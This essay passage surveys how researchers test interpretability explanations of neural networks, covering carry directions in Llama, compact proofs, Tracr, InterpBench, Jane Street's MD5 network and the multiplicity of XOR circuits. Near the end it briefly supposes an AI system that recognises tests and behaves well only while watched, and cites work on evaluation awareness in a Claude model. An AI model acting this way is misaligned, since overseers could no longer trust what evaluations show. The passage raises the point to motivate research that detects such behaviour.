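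The carry in two-digit addition looks like a case of this. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, a rotation alone did not find a carry variable, but a rotation followed by a small linear adjustment did, and swaps then changed the answer by ten as predicted. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and changes along a perpendicular direction moved the answer up or down. Removing both directions from the layer lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use these directions, though not proof, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss. The result also fits the earlier finding that language models add by combining partial clues.

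A successful swap therefore shows that a direction can control the answer, but not that the network normally relies on it. Removing the direction is an easy way to check for that reliance.

### Proving a bound on accuracy

A proof covers every input, not just the sample that swaps and output comparisons usually cover. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no ReLU neurons, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

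The explanation is that the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the list 20, 21, 5, 3, the 21 gets about 77% of the attention and the 20 gets nearly all the rest, so 21 ends up with the highest score.

One can prove a network's accuracy without any explanation by running it on all 16.8 million possible lists. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip cases, and assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. For example, attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on lists that mix them. These are the average guarantees for the 151 networks:

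| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group together numbers well below the largest | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use a cheaper limit on errors in the attention scores | About 2 million | 31.6% |

By this standard, a good explanation yields a high guarantee from a short proof. The results give this standard some support, because among proofs of about the same length, guarantees were higher for networks whose weights were closer to the simplified version in the proof.

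A low guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is wrong, however, because the networks' true accuracy was close to 100% throughout. The attention scores come from multiplying four tables of weights, each close to a simple pattern with small errors left over. A proof that simplifies every table has to assume these errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up. ARC, which funded the work, now aims instead for accurate estimates, which don't have to allow for the worst case.

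### Networks with known answers

Researchers can also test the method that produced an explanation by applying it to a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and co-authors introduced in 2023, translates a program in the language RASP into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can run the method on that transformer and measure how much of the program it recovers. For example, if the true circuit has ten connections and the method returns twelve, eight of them correct, it has missed two and wrongly included four.

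A method that explains compiled weights well may not work on trained ones. Tracr gives the program's variables separate directions and leaves unused weights at zero, whereas nothing in training requires variables to be kept separate. A method that looks for one variable per neuron could therefore do well on a compiled network and fail on a trained network that computes the same thing.

InterpBench, a 2024 collection by Rohan Gupta and co-authors, narrows this gap. The researchers chose a circuit in advance and trained each transformer until swaps inside it had the effects the circuit predicts. The training also penalised any influence on the answer from parts outside the circuit. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, and researchers still know which parts compute the answer. But ordinary training includes no such penalty, so these networks may still be easier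 to interpret than most.

Stephen Casper's puzzles used networks trained in the ordinary way and kept only the labelling rule secret. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII* presents a correct solution to one puzzle, which used an image classifier. Knowing the labelling rule doesn't show how the network applies it, so the solvers also ran their own intervention tests.

### A network that computes MD5

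The trading firm Jane Street published a network its staff had designed by hand and challenged readers to work out what it does. According to Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, the network has about 2,500 layers of whole-number weights and outputs 0 for almost every text. A student named Alex recovered its full mechanism.

Alex began at the end of the network. The last two layers compare 16 numbers with 16 stored ones. For a number v and a stored number x, they compute

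ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

which is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is 1 only if all of them match.

The remaining layers were much harder. Alex merged neurons that only passed a value along or duplicated one another, which cut the network from about two million nodes to 75,000. Automatic solvers still could not find an input that made the network output 1.

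Alex found the answer by thinking about who had made the network. A puzzle designer would want a function that is hard to run backwards, such as a *hash function*, which turns any text into a scrambled number of fixed length. The layer widths also repeated the same pattern 32 times, and hash functions work in repeated blocks. Alex compared the values entering the final check with the outputs of several common hash functions, and the outputs of one, MD5, matched.

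The match failed for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex paired the neurons with the variables of MD5 and traced the fault to the first seven layers. MD5 uses the length of the text in bits, split into bytes that can hold at most 255. A length of 384 should become 128 and 1, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384, but the network stored 384 and 0. Alex could then describe an altered version of MD5 that made the same mistakes as the network. Jane Street had not known about the bug. (The text that makes the network output 1 turned out to be two English words, which Alex found by trying pairs from a long word list.)

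An explanation has passed a very demanding test if it predicts errors that even the network's designers didn't know about. But Alex identified the function by guessing what a person had intended, and only then read the neurons to confirm it. This method is rarely available for a trained network, which may compute something that has no name.

### Many explanations for one network

The MD5 network has a known design, so an explanation of it can be checked against that design. With a trained network, several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network that had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The one they studied had two hidden layers of three neurons, few enough for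 a computer to try every possible circuit.

A network that Méloux and colleagues trained on XOR contained 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be labelled as logic gates in about 536 ways that fitted their activations. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to map them onto the network. They found perfect mappings for both, 159 in all. In a larger experiment, going from two to five neurons per layer raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one labelled circuit.

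Some of this variety probably arises because the task is simple. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so many labels can fit a neuron equally well. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, although the decline levelled off after four gates. But the problem also occurs outside logic gates. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

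In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if the mapping can take any form, almost any algorithm is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that each layer can be set to produce any possible output. An unrestricted mapping can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations, looks up the value of the algorithm's variable for that input, and supplies new activations that lead to the algorithm's answer.

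Experiments showed that such mappings can also be learned. Sutter and colleagues used a neural network as the mapping and tested language models on sentences that end with one of two names. Swaps agreed with the algorithm 100% of the time, even in models with random weights that could not do the task, which means the mapping itself had supplied the algorithm.

### Can anything narrow the choice?

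One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. Linear mappings can't act as lookup tables, and in the same experiments they came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. But the carry in Llama shows that even a nearly rotational mapping can mislead. Linear mappings can also be too strict. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store each symbol in a sequence as a vector's direction and the symbol's position as the vector's size. No linear mapping can separate the two. Restricting the mapping therefore relies on an assumption about how the network stores information, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

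Another reply is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues fitted their flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Geiger and colleagues argue that a mapping explains little unless it also predicts what the network will do in new situations. They accept that even a contrived mapping shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because it gives complete control over the outputs. Suppose a model can judge whether a price in dollars lies between two limits. If researchers have located the comparison inside the model, they can check whether a price in Turkish lira reaches the same variables, and so predict whether the model will judge it correctly. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which this kind of evidence helped predict performance on altered tasks.

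Testing on new inputs of the same kind is not enough, though. The misleading carry direction worked even on sums that the search had never used, and only the removal test revealed the problem.

A preference for shorter explanations would also exclude the lookup table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the balance between fit and length as a score:

score = log(probability of the observed behaviour given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

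If complexity is measured in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, a clause that adds ten bits is worth including only if it makes the observed behaviour more than 1,024 times as probable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation "hard to vary" if no small edit improves its score. ARC's surprise accounting makes a similar trade-off between complexity and fit, as do compact proofs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a promising approach.

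Simplicity is a difficult criterion to apply because it can be measured in several ways. The number of parts in an explanation, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it can rank the same two explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that having one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They also consider the view that having several explanations is no problem as long as each one is useful for prediction or control.

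### Full or partial understanding?

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Researchers disagree about which to pursue first.

ARC wants to fully understand small networks before moving to large ones. *Predicting a network without running*, by the blogger jamesrahenry, gives a reason for this order. A capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well only during it, so researchers can't tell from its outputs what it would do in unusual situations. They could tell with a method that predicts behaviour from the weights, and small networks let them develop that method on problems where they can check the answer.

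Others have given up on completeness as a near-term aim. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to work it can test on current models, using measurable tasks connected to safety. In one of the examples, Anthropic researchers studied whether a Claude model detects that it is being evaluated, and simple activation steering worked better than more complex methods.

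There is a strong case for using partial readings when people can measure whether they help. A monitor that catches more bad behaviour than the alternatives is useful even if nobody can explain every neuron behind it. The risk is that a reading works for a different reason than people suppose, as the carry direction did, and then fails without warning on unfamiliar inputs. Full understanding would remove that risk, but so far researchers have come close to it only in very small or specially designed networks.

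In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose aiming instead for a theory of how training works that predicts broad statistics, such as a network's overall performance, and leaves out most of the detail. They compare it to physics, which can describe a gas without following every particle. They expect the theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, which are the ones other researchers have explained most fully.
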